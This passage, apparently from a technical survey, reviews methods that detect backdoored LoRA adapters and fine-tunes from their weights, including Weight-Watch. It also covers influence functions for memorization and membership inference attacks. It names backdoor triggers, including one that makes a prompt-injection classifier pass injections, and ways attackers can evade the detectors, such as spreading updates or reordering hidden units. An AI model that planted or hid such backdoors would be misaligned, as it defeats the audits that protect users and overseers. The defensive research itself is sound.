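For example, an update with singular values of 9, 1, 1 and 1 has a concentration of 9/12, or 0.75, and an entropy of 0.84. If the singular values are 3, 3, 3 and 3, the concentration is 0.25 and the entropy is 1.39, the maximum for four values.

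The detector calculates these statistics for four attention matrices in one layer (query, key, value and output), which gives 20 numbers per adapter. A logistic regression combines them into a score. Computing the numbers requires only the adapter, but fitting the regression requires adapters known to be clean or poisoned.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested the detector on the Llama, Qwen and Gemma model families. For each family, they used 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters for calibration, and 50 of each for testing. The benign calibration adapters came from eight datasets covering tasks such as coding and answering questions. Half of the poisoned adapters responded to the rare token "cf" and half to the phrase "Important update:", and between 1% and 5% of their training examples were poisoned. The detector classified every test adapter correctly.

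The detector flagged none of the 50 benign adapters, but its false positive rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence, and a rate that high would flag many benign adapters in a large library. The test adapters also had the same two triggers as the calibration adapters, so the result does not show that the detector would recognize a new kind of backdoor.

Nor does it show that the same signs of poisoning apply to every model. The researchers fitted a separate detector for each family, and the most informative statistic differed between them. These are the AUCs of each statistic on its own, averaged over the four matrices:

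| Statistic | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Frobenius norm | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Concentration | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Entropy | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Kurtosis | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know about the detector. An attacker who knew about it could try to spread the malicious update over more directions or matrices. Doing so might weaken the backdoor, but they did not test how much.

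### A second study with different signs

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) also separated clean and poisoned adapters perfectly, but with a different statistic. The adapters turned the language model Qwen 2.5 1.5B into a classifier for prompt injections, inputs written to override a model's instructions. The backdoor made the classifier label an injection as benign if it began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard.

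For each of the 196 matrices that an adapter changed, Lelle divided the update's Frobenius norm by the square root of its number of entries. The standard deviation of these 196 values was higher in all 30 poisoned adapters than in any of the four clean ones. Measures of singular-value concentration, the sign that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expected, barely separated the two groups, with AUCs of 0.52 to 0.64.

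The norms were less reliable on other base models:

| Base model | Clean and poisoned adapters | AUC, spread of norms | AUC, average norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 4 and 30 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 and 19 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3 and 3 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

On the 7B model, changing the training seed affected the spread more than poisoning did, and none of the 19 statistics tested had an AUC above 0.70. The perfect result on Llama is weak evidence because, with three adapters in each group, a meaningless statistic has a one-in-ten chance of separating the groups perfectly in one direction or the other.

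Thresholds also depend on the adapter's rank. The threshold for rank 16 missed all three poisoned adapters of rank 8 and flagged all three clean adapters of rank 32. This problem is easier to solve because an auditor can read the rank from the adapter's files and use a separate threshold for each rank.

### Whether the detectors respond to the backdoor

A detector can separate the two groups without detecting the backdoor itself, if their training differed in some other way. Lelle's results for Qwen 2.5 1.5B suggest that this happened. "Attack success" in this table is the share of injections that the adapter labelled as benign when the trigger was present:

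| Poisoned examples | Attack success | Spread of norms (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 1.02–1.05 |
| 3 | 0% | 1.06 |
| 5 | 0% | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1.7% | 1.11 |
| 25 | 100% | 1.11 |
| 50 | 100% | 1.13 |

With ten poisoned examples the backdoor did not work, yet the spread was about the same as with 25, when it worked every time. The spread seems to depend on the presence of poisoned examples, whether or not they create a backdoor, so it could help catch failed attacks. But the poisoned examples are injections labelled as benign, which contradicts the rest of the training data, and ordinary labelling mistakes might have a similar effect.

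Unusual but harmless training data can also concentrate an update's singular values. Altaf fine-tuned two small models on different kinds of text and measured how much of each update's squared Frobenius norm lay in its strongest direction. In one model, the share was 4.2% for instruction data and 9.0% for Wikipedia articles with their words shuffled. In the other, it was 8.3% and 21.0%. These were full fine-tunes rather than LoRA adapters, and none contained a backdoor.

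This possibility is hard to rule out for the 20-number detector, because Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues list the datasets behind their benign adapters but not those behind the poisoned ones. They do provide some evidence that the backdoor itself affects the weights. In the Llama adapters, they converted the strongest direction of the output matrix's update into a ranked list of words and looked for forms of "HACK", the planted response. With 5% poisoning, the first such word ranked about fifth on average. With 1% poisoning, the top 20 usually contained no such word, as with benign adapters. The detector still flagged every poisoned test adapter, so it must often have relied on something less specific than the planted word.

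A better control would be an adapter trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. If a detector also flagged this adapter, it would be detecting the trigger's presence in the training data rather than a backdoor. Neither study used such controls.

### Weight-Watch

Weight-Watch, a method from Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, needs no collection of clean and poisoned models. It combines weight inspection with monitoring of the model in use:

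1. It subtracts the base model from the fine-tuned one in two matrices per layer, the output matrix of the attention block and the last matrix of the MLP block. Both add their results directly to the model's running internal state.
2. It finds the 20 strongest output directions of each difference, using its singular values.
3. It runs the model on ordinary conversations and records the range of cosine similarities between the internal state and each direction.
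4. It flags a new input if any similarity falls outside the recorded range.

The first two steps inspect the weights without any inputs. The third requires ordinary conversations, and the fourth requires the suspicious input. Weight-Watch can therefore block a trigger when someone uses it, but it can't show an auditor in advance that the model has a backdoor.

The false positive rate falls as the method processes more ordinary inputs. After *n* inputs, the next one has about a 2/*n* chance of setting a new maximum or minimum along a given direction. With 1,000 directions and 50,000 inputs, the false positive rate is at most about 4%. In the backdoor tests it was below 1%, presumably because the same unusual inputs tend to be extreme along many directions.

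Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine kinds of backdoored model, all trained to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. In eight of them, Weight-Watch flagged 93% to 100% of the triggered conversations by the end of the model's reply. It flagged only 67% in the ninth, a LoRA model that responded to any of three triggers, although the paper's text reports 93% to 100% for all nine. The researchers attribute the lower rate to two of the triggers, "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary conversations. But a replication with rarer triggers reached only 70%, so the common triggers explain at most part of the shortfall.

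The quality of the fine-tuning also seems to affect detection. An earlier set of fully fine-tuned models, which often wrote incoherently, had average detection rates of 56% to 99%, depending on the type of trigger. After Zhong and Raghunathan retrained them on better data, the rates were 93% to 100%.

They also tested models that developers had trained to "unlearn" a topic, and counted how often Weight-Watch flagged questions about it:

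| Model | Unlearned topic | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHP | Harry Potter | 91.0% | 1.8% |
| Zephyr-RMU | Hazardous biology and hacking | 36.2% | 0.7% |
| Circuit Breaker | Harmful content | 95.4% | 0.9% |

An intervention on Zephyr-RMU showed that the flagged directions affect the model's behaviour. Unlearning had lowered its accuracy on questions about hazardous biology from 63.7% to 31.2%. Removing the directions from its internal state raised accuracy to 56.2%, but with settings that increased the false positive rate to 8.5%. The same intervention mostly failed on WHP, which kept giving wrong answers about Harry Potter.

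For some models, the test worked only when the base model's weights were subtracted. Zhong and Raghunathan repeated it on five backdoored models, using directions from the full weights instead of the difference. Detection remained perfect for two of them, at a false positive rate of about 10%. For another, it fell from 99% to 7%, no better than flagging inputs at random.

The strongest directions are an incomplete record of the fine-tuning data. In OLMo 7B's public fine-tuning data, politics made up about 2% to 4% of the sampled examples, but none of the automatically generated descriptions of the directions mentioned it. Prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up only about 0.1% of the data, and three descriptions mentioned them. An auditor who finds no direction for a topic therefore can't conclude that the developer left it out of the data.

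### Reading the directions as words

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) use the same directions without monitoring any conversations. They convert each direction into a ranked list of words by estimating how it would affect the model's output. If a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top of some lists. The conversion uses a matrix calculated from the base model and general text, so it needs some data but no inputs that contain the trigger.

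Researchers tested five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, in 12 settings counting variants. In 11 of them, the best version of the method placed a word associated with the backdoor among its first ten. However, the researchers chose the words to look for in advance, while an auditor would have to recognize the suspicious word among many harmless ones. They therefore describe the score as a way to compare methods, not as a detector.

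Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained controls, which the adapter studies lacked, on the same triggered prompts with normal answers. Two apparent successes did not depend on the backdoor. In one, the lists for a LoRA model that complied with harmful requests contained words associated with refusals. In the other, a search for the trigger ranked it first or second for some backdoors but just as high in a control, so the search had found what the model learned to read during fine-tuning rather than what activated the backdoor.

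Comparing the weights of the base and fine-tuned models has an advantage over comparing their outputs or internal activity on ordinary text. An attacker can defeat output and activity comparisons by penalizing the model during fine-tuning whenever it differs from the base model on inputs without the trigger. This penalty hardly affected the best weight-based method.

But other evasions work against weight differences. Reordering the hidden units, which doesn't affect the output, makes the difference from the base model large in every direction and can hide the backdoor. Zhong and Raghunathan note that the unusual size of the difference would reveal the reordering. An attacker can also train only the matrices that read the internal state, which leaves the matrices that write to it, the ones Weight-Watch examines, identical to the base model's.

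## Influence functions as a measure of memorization

The difference between a fine-tuned model and its base can suggest what kind of data the developer used, but it can't show which training example is responsible for a particular output. Influence functions estimate, without retraining, how a model would change if one training example had been missing. If the estimate shows that the model would get that example wrong without training on it, the model has probably memorized it.

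### The formula

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the method from statistics into deep learning. The derivation has four steps:

1. At the end of training, the average loss is at a minimum, so the gradients of the *n* training examples cancel out.
2. Removing example *z* also removes its gradient, *g*_z, which leaves an imbalance of −*g*_z/*n*.
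3. The weights move until the gradients cancel again. A small move Δ*θ* changes the average gradient by *H*Δ*θ*, where *H* is the Hessian, so the required move is about *H*⁻¹*g*_z/*n*.
4. Multiplying this move by the gradient on a test example gives the change in the loss on that example:

change in test loss ≈ (1/*n*) × *g*_testᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*_z

The inverse Hessian divides each component of the gradient by the curvature in that direction. Removing an example therefore shifts the weights most in directions that the other examples do little to constrain. In the earlier example of the memorized poem, a gradient along the poem direction counts about ten times as much as one of the same size along the grammar direction.

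If the test example is *z* itself, the result is its self-influence, an estimate of how much the loss on *z* would rise if *z* had been left out of training. Counterfactual memorization measures a similar difference, but averages it over many training runs.

### A close fit that depends on one point

In linear regression, we can calculate exactly how removing a point changes the fit. Suppose we fit a line through the origin to the points (1, 1) and (3, 4). The best slope is 1.3, which predicts 3.9 at *x* = 3 and leaves a residual of 0.1. Without the second point, the slope would be 1, the prediction at *x* = 3 would be 3 and the residual would be 1.0.

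The leverage of a point, *h*, is how far the prediction at that point moves when its own value rises by 1. Here it is 3²/(1² + 3²), or 0.9. In general:

residual without the point = residual with the point / (1 − *h*)

This gives 0.1/0.1 = 1.0, as above. The training error was small almost entirely because of the point itself. One can't infer this from the slope of 1.3, because leverage depends on the positions of the training points.

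The influence formula underestimates the effect of removing the point. It divides the point's gradient, which has size 0.3, by the total curvature of 10, and so predicts that the slope will fall by 0.03, which would raise the residual only to 0.19. The estimate is too low because the curvature still includes the removed point. Without that point the curvature is 1, which gives the correct fall of 0.3. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) builds on this correction, known as a Newton step, and adds up the steps for single examples to estimate the effect of removing a group.

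The problem is worst for models that fit their training data perfectly. With squared error, a residual of zero means a gradient of zero, so the formula gives the example no influence even if the fit depends on it entirely. A classifier's loss usually never reaches zero, but its gradients on memorized examples can still become very small.

### Early tests and the cost of retraining

Koh and Liang compared their influence estimates with the results of actual retraining, and the two matched closely for a linear classifier of handwritten digits. For a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, the correlation was 0.86 across the 100 most influential images. They also flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 4,147 emails used to train a spam filter. Checking the emails in order of self-influence found the wrong labels faster than checking those with the highest training loss first.

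Feldman and Zhang avoided the approximation by retraining thousands of networks for each dataset. They used the same runs to find which test images each memorized image helped the networks classify. On ImageNet, they found 1,462 test images on which the networks' accuracy depended substantially on at least one memorized training image of the same class, and for 1,298 of these it depended on only one.

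They also tried retraining only the last layer, which was 720 times faster. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, this found 38 images with memorization scores above 0.25, whereas full retraining found 18,099. Most of the memorization was in the earlier layers, so a weight inspection method that examines only the last layer could also miss most memorized images.

### Do the estimates match retraining?

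Later tests were less encouraging. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) tested small networks trained to classify iris flowers. The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. On ImageNet, even the effects measured by retraining were noisy. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) attributed part of the apparent fragility to the procedures used in such tests.

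Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argue that the estimates are accurate answers to a different question. Retraining from scratch can lead to a quite different network, while the formula describes a small adjustment to the existing one. They therefore defined a new target, the proximal Bregman response function. It measures how the network changes when training reduces the weight of one example while keeping the parameters and the other predictions close to their current values. These are the rank correlations between the influence estimates and three measured effects on MNIST:

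| Network | Retraining from scratch | Further training without the example | Proximal target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

This reply is only partly reassuring about memorization, because the counterfactual score is defined by retraining from scratch, and the correlations with retraining from scratch were close to zero. However, Bae and colleagues obtained those correlations by removing 20 randomly chosen examples per network and measuring the loss on test images. Most single examples hardly affect the loss on a test image, so the randomness of training can hide their effects. A memorized example has a much larger effect on the network's prediction for that same example, which should be easier to detect. An auditor may also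 be more interested in the network under inspection than in an average over retrained networks.

### The first study of large language models

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. They approximated the Hessian with EK-FAC, a version of K-FAC that corrects the estimated curvature in each direction. They chose six famous passages that the model could complete, including part of the Gettysburg Address, and searched the training data for the most influential sequences. The top results always contained the passage. For typical answers from an AI assistant, they found no clear case of copying, and no single sequence had a dominant influence.

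The search covered only part of the training data, so it could have missed the source of some answers. The scores were also sensitive to word order. Training sequences that mentioned the first US president and then George Washington influenced the completion "George Washington", but sequences with the two phrases reversed had almost no influence.

The test with famous passages also shows that a high influence score for one copy of a passage doesn't mean the model needed that copy. The 100 most influential sequences for a famous quotation all contained nearly the same text, so removing any one of them would probably have made little difference.

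### Near-duplicates hide memorization

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured how near-duplicates affect self-influence. They fine-tuned 1,000 copies of a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, each on a random half of 1,500 questions and answers. Some answers appeared in five versions that differed by a word or part of a word.

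| Type of record | Self-influence | Similarity of output to the true answer | Largest influence / second largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique | 1.41 | 0.07 | 9.1 |
| With near-duplicates | 0.50 | 0.36 | 1.3 |

The models reproduced the near-duplicated answers about five times as closely, although the self-influence of these records was only about a third as high. Meeus and colleagues measured influence by retraining, so approximation error doesn't explain this result. Leaving out one version has little effect if the model can learn the answer from the other four. A private letter that appears on several websites could therefore have low self-influence even if a model can recite it. The ratio of the largest influence to the second largest is a better warning sign, but calculating it requires the influence of every training record on the letter.

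### Better estimates in 2025 and 2026

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded that influence functions perform poorly in most settings. They attributed this to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, fine-tuning that stops before the loss reaches a minimum, and the weak link between changes in parameters and changes in behaviour.

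Better calculations can reduce the first of these problems. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) found that more accurate curvature consistently gave better influence scores, though only in small networks trained on 1,617 images of digits. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) starts from the EK-FAC estimate and refines it over hundreds of steps. Its predictions had a rank correlation of around 0.5 with the results of retraining in many settings. For a convolutional network, averaging the scores of several separately trained networks gave a correlation of 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC alone.

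Wang and colleagues also found that good estimates require the low-curvature directions, the same directions that Merullo and colleagues removed to suppress recitation. These directions are also the hardest to estimate, because a small error in a curvature close to zero becomes a large error after division.

The agreement is weaker for language models. *dattri-LLM* (2026), a software library paper, compared EK-FAC scores with a leave-one-out reference in three tests. The rank correlations were 0.66, 0.43 and 0.40, and analysing 64 outputs took from 17 seconds to 57 minutes. A compressed version reduced the longest time to about two minutes, but its correlation in that test was 0.30.

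In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influential examples contain what the model learned from them. They trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained a grammatical construction or fact, and analysed the cases that only the model trained on all the data got right. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten most influential training sentences contained the construction. For reflexives, such as "the boy hurt himself", the figure was at most 30%, while an ordinary keyword search scored 100%.

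The results for facts were also weak. At most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both parts of the fact. In a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% mentioned only one part, such as Paris but not France. Such sentences might still have helped the model, since it needs to learn about Paris as well as its link to France. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) supports this interpretation for grammar. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, it found that removing influential sentences that didn't contain the construction lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences. But an auditor can't assume that a highly ranked sentence is the source of a fact.

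### Cumulative Sample Gradient

*Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients* (Ravikumar, Soufleri et al., ICLR 2026) avoids the inverse Hessian. It uses the observation that networks tend to learn typical examples early and memorize unusual ones later. Its score, Cumulative Sample Gradient, measures how sensitive the loss on an example is to small changes in the input, summed over the course of training. An example that the network learns late has more time to accumulate a high score.

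The score correlates strongly with Feldman and Zhang's memorization score and takes up to 100,000 times less computation. It is also about 140 times faster than input curvature, an earlier measure that averages the curvature of the loss around each input over all of training (*Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, 2023).

Part of the saving comes from stopping early, when the norm of the weights peaks. Ravikumar and colleagues propose this as a stopping rule that needs no validation data. It may not work for every network, since the norm kept growing and never peaked in Prakash and Martin's main run on handwritten digits.

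A developer can record the gradients during training at almost no extra cost. An auditor who receives only the final weights can't reconstruct them.

### Shortcuts and poisoned examples

Koh and Liang compared influence functions with weight inspection on a shortcut. They trained a linear model to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital, after removing most of the children from the data. Three of the four remaining children had been readmitted, and the model went on to misclassify many children. Its weight for "child" did not stand out, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights. But when they calculated each training patient's influence on the prediction for one misclassified child, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. A related calculation, which estimates the effect of changing a training input, identified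 the "child" feature as an important cause.

The researchers needed a wrong prediction to start from, and the shortcut came from only four records. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses the same approach to look for misleading patterns in text data. Most shortcuts, however, come from many examples. If thousands of photographs show waterbirds on water, removing one changes almost nothing, so an auditor would have to look for what the most influential photographs have in common.

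Backdoors have the same redundancy. In Lelle's experiment, the backdoor worked every time with either 25 or 50 poisoned examples, so removing one of the 50 would probably have had no visible effect. *Bergson* (2026), which describes another software library, explains that these methods assume the effect of removing a group is roughly the sum of the effects of removing each member alone. That sum could be close to zero for the 50 poisoned examples, even though removing all of them would eliminate the backdoor.

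Ranking training examples by influence can still be useful when the estimated sizes of the effects are wrong. If an auditor has an input with the trigger, the poisoned examples may be among the most influential on the model's response, as copies of the Gettysburg Address were for the text of the speech. Without the trigger, the auditor can only search for suspicious records by self-influence. This worked for randomly flipped labels, but poisoned examples with the same trigger support one another, so each may have low self-influence, as near-duplicates do.

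An attacker can also use influence functions. Koh and Liang used them to alter training images in ways people could not see. For 57% of the test images they targeted, altering one of the 1,800 training images was enough to reverse the prediction, although they retrained only the last layer.

### What an outside evaluator can use

Influence functions can identify the training examples responsible for a model's behavior, which most forms of weight inspection can't do. But finding the most influential example requires the gradient of every candidate, which means passing the entire training set through the model, and an outside evaluator usually has no access to that data. Some newer methods trace the effect of each example through the whole training process, so the developer would have to run them during training or keep detailed logs of it.

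An evaluator who suspects that a model has memorized a particular record could calculate the record's self-influence, using public text to estimate the curvature. But the formula also gives a score for records that the model was not trained on, because it treats adding an example as the reverse of removing one. An unusual new record can score highly because the model predicts it badly and its gradient is large. So high self-influence is evidence of memorization only if the evaluator already knows that the record was in the training data.

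## Membership inference, and whether weights can predict it

Membership inference is the task of determining, from a model and a record, whether the record was in the model's training data. The answer can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on records of patients with HIV, anyone who can show that a person's record was in the training data learns that the person has HIV.

Researchers usually test an attack on a mixture of members (records from the training set) and non-members (new records from the same source). The simplest attack labels a record a member if the model's loss on it is low. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) tested this attack on a CIFAR10 classifier with a test accuracy of 92%. The attack was right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where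 the attack should have been most reliable, only 48% were members. An image may have a low loss because it is easy to classify, even if the model was not trained on it.

### The likelihood ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues allow for the difficulty of each record with LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack:

1. It trains many shadow models, which imitate the target model, on random halves of a dataset. About half of them therefore train on any given record.
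2. It gives each model a score for the record, φ = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability that the model assigns to the correct label.
3. It fits one normal distribution to the scores of the models trained with the record, and another to the scores of those trained without it.
4. It finds the target model's score and divides the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second. A high ratio suggests membership.

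Suppose the target model gives the correct label of an unusual cat photograph a probability of 98.2%, which is a score of 4. The shadow models trained with the photograph average a score of 4, and those trained without it average 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The likelihood ratio is then e^(3²/2), or about 90, which is strong evidence of membership.

The target model might also give a typical cat photograph a score of 4. If models trained with that photograph give it an average score of 4.2, and models trained without it give it 3.8, the ratio is 1, so the score provides no evidence about whether the target model was trained on it. An attack based on loss alone would treat the two photographs identically.

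Comparing shadow models trained with and without a record measures much the same effect as the counterfactual memorization score, which is based on the same comparison. LiRA then estimates which of the two groups the target model belongs to.

An offline version uses less compute. It trains only models that exclude the record and calculates how often such a model would score at least as high as the target. In the example, this frequency is 0.13% for the unusual cat and 42% for the typical one. An auditor can train these models before knowing which records to test.

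LiRA uses the target model's outputs, not its weights, but it needs suitable data and usually dozens of shadow models. Carlini and colleagues used 256 for most datasets and found little benefit beyond 64. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) still describes LiRA as the main benchmark for newer attacks.

### Why success at a low false positive rate matters

On CIFAR10, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 8.4% of members and the loss attack identified none. Accuracy hides this difference, because LiRA was right 63.8% of the time and the loss attack 59.4%. AUC can hide it too, because more than half of it typically comes from false positive rates that would be useless in practice.

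Even a false positive rate of 0.1% can be too high when members are rare. If 1,000 of a million candidate records were members, LiRA would correctly identify 84 of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 non-members. At a false positive rate of 0.001%, it identified 2.2% of members, so in this example it would correctly identify 22 and wrongly flag about ten non-members.

The two measures of success also relate differently to overfitting. Across three image datasets, Carlini and colleagues found that LiRA's AUC rose with the generalization gap. But at low false positive rates, the CIFAR10 models were easier to attack than the ImageNet models, even though the CIFAR10 models generalized much better. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified a hundred times as many members in some CIFAR10 models as in others with identical gaps. A measure that predicts the gap well could therefore miss the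 models that expose individual records.

### What RMIA makes cheaper

*Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri, 2023) reduces the number of shadow models needed by also using ordinary records from the same population. Its attack, RMIA, divides the target model's probability for a record's correct label by an estimate of the average probability across comparable models. If the two are 0.9 and 0.6, the ratio is 1.5. RMIA then calculates the same ratio for many of the population records. In the simplest version, the membership score is the share of those records with an equal or lower ratio, so if 97% have a ratio of 1.5 or less, the score is 0.97.

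With one shadow model on CIFAR10, RMIA had an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.53 for LiRA. With 254 shadow models, both reached 0.72. Extra shadow models help RMIA more when an auditor needs a low false positive rate. At a rate of 0.01%, it identified 1.2% of members with one shadow model, 2.9% with four and 4.3% with 254.

### Strong attacks on language models

Language models are harder to attack because developers train them on huge datasets, often in a single pass, so each record has little effect. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested whether stronger attacks would overcome this. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to one billion parameters, and used 128 shadow models per attack. They chose LiRA because it worked better than RMIA on these models.

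When each model was trained for one pass on an amount of data typical for its size, LiRA's AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70. The largest model was among the hardest to attack, but vulnerability did not change steadily with size. Repeating the data had a clearer effect, raising the AUC for a model with 140 million parameters from 0.57 to 0.80 over ten passes. Larger models were more vulnerable when the dataset size was fixed, so the results do not show that today's much larger models are safe.

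Some earlier studies reported AUCs of around 0.8 for less compute-intensive attacks on language models, but their non-members were texts published after the models' training data ended. An attack can do well on such a test by detecting newer text. Hayes and colleagues avoided this by choosing members and non-members at random from the same collection.

In *Beyond Compression*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested low-compute attacks that use no shadow models. They fine-tuned three language models on only 200 mathematics problems for 10 or 20 passes, to make memorization as easy to detect as possible. The attacks' AUCs were still only 0.51 to 0.65. For one model, the AUC was already about 0.65 before this fine-tuning, so much of the attack's apparent success on that model came from differences between the problems used for fine-tuning and those left out. A stronger attack might have done better.

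*Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a move towards testing whole datasets, which combines weak signals from many records. If training on a record raises its score by 0.2 standard deviations, the AUC for single records is about 0.56, but the averages of 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members would differ by about 4.5 standard errors. Such a test could show that a developer used a collection of articles, but not which ones, and it requires non-members that are otherwise similar to the members.

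### Whether parameters add anything to outputs

Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, argue that the best possible attack needs only the loss. They assume that training produces a set of weights *θ* with a probability proportional to:

e^(−total training loss / *T*)

Here *T* measures the randomness of training. To test a record, one compares the probability of the actual weights if the record was in the training set with their probability if it was not. The losses on all the other records appear in both and cancel out. What remains is:

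*s* = (τ − ℓ) / *T*

ℓ is the target model's loss on the record and τ is roughly the typical loss of models that have not trained on it. If τ is 1.2, ℓ is 0.2 and *T* is 0.5, then *s* is 2. If half of the candidates are members, the probability of membership is 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or 88%. The weights matter only through the loss, so an attacker who can observe the loss gains nothing from seeing them.

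Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, reply that ordinary training does not produce weights with these probabilities. The assumption suits a procedure that adds carefully chosen noise and shrinks its steps towards zero, whereas standard training takes finite steps on random batches. For standard training, they derive a score that also depends on *H*⁻¹*g*, the inverse Hessian times the record's gradient, which is also used in influence functions. The main additional terms are the length of this vector and its alignment with the corresponding vector for the rest of the training data.

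The Inverse Hessian Attack needs no shadow models. On a dataset of shopping records, it had an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.64 for LiRA. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it identified 7.5% of members, compared with 1.0% for LiRA. The results were close on two image datasets, with LiRA ahead on one.

However, the attack needs every other training record and performs much worse without them. To check whether this knowledge explained the attack's advantage, Suri and colleagues compared it with an output-based attack that had the same records. On a smaller version of the shopping data, its AUC was 0.79, compared with 0.74 for the output-based attack. This suggests that the weights did help, but the output-based attack used only shadow models trained without the record being tested, so a better one might have done as well.

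The experiments also used tiny networks, with at most 32 units per hidden layer in the main comparison. The theory assumes that removing one record leaves the Hessian unchanged, which is least plausible for unusual records, which networks are most likely to memorize. In practice, researchers still focus on outputs. According to *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026), attacks that use only outputs are nearly as effective as those that also use parameters.

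### ImpMIA

*ImpMIA* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026) uses the weights to infer membership without needing the exact training set. It starts from the KKT condition, under which a network's weights are a weighted sum of gradients from its training examples. Haim and colleagues used this condition to search for unknown images. ImpMIA instead takes a pool of real candidate images and searches only for the coefficients that best reproduce the weights. Images with large coefficients are probably members of the training set.

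Fixing the candidate images makes the problem much easier. If there are fewer candidates than weights and no candidate's gradient is a weighted sum of the others, at most one set of coefficients can reproduce the weights exactly. But in theory only examples near the boundary between classes have positive coefficients, so an image with a small coefficient may still have been used in training.

Golbari and colleagues compared ImpMIA with LiRA on CINIC-10, a larger collection of images in the same ten classes as CIFAR10. The table gives the share of members each attack caught at a false positive rate of 0.01%:

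| What the attacker does not know | LiRA | ImpMIA |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing missing | 7.59% | 3.67% |
| Training settings | 5.81% | 3.67% |
| Which candidates come from the training distribution | 3.73% | 3.28% |
| Share of candidates that are members | 5.70% | 5.19% |
| All three | 2.27% | 5.32% |

LiRA caught more members than ImpMIA when only one of these was missing, whichever it was, and ImpMIA was ahead only when all three were missing. Part of ImpMIA's rise from 3.67% to 5.32% may come from the larger candidate pool, which affects how this rate is measured. RMIA caught less than 1% of members in every case, even with nothing missing. Golbari and colleagues attribute this to a training procedure different from the one in RMIA's original tests.

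ImpMIA is useful when an auditor has the weights and a large pool that probably contains much of the training data, but does not know how the developer trained the model. It remained competitive when the pool contained only 10% of the training set. It is less suitable for checking a single patient's file, because the method has to explain the weights using the whole pool.

### Predicting LiRA from weight spectra

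All of these attacks need candidate records. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (Preen and Smith, 2026) examines whether the weights can predict how vulnerable a whole model is, without any records. The motivation comes from trusted research environments, which are secure facilities where researchers analyse sensitive data. Staff there have to check trained models before releasing them, and running LiRA on every model takes a lot of computation.

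Preen and Smith trained 44 networks on CIFAR10 and 44 on Volkert, a table of 58,310 records with 180 numerical features and ten classes. The networks had between one and eight hidden layers, with 512 to 4,096 units in each. They trained each of the 11 architectures at two learning rates, with and without weight decay. They attacked every network using LiRA with 64 shadow models, then compared the results with measures from WeightWatcher, including the power-law exponent α. Another measure, Log α-Norm, raises each eigenvalue of a layer to the power α and takes the logarithm of the sum, so it reflects both the shape and the scale of the spectrum.

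These are the rank correlations with LiRA's AUC and with its true positive rate (TPR) at a false positive rate of 0.1%:

| Measure | AUC, CIFAR10 | AUC, Volkert | TPR, CIFAR10 | TPR, Volkert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
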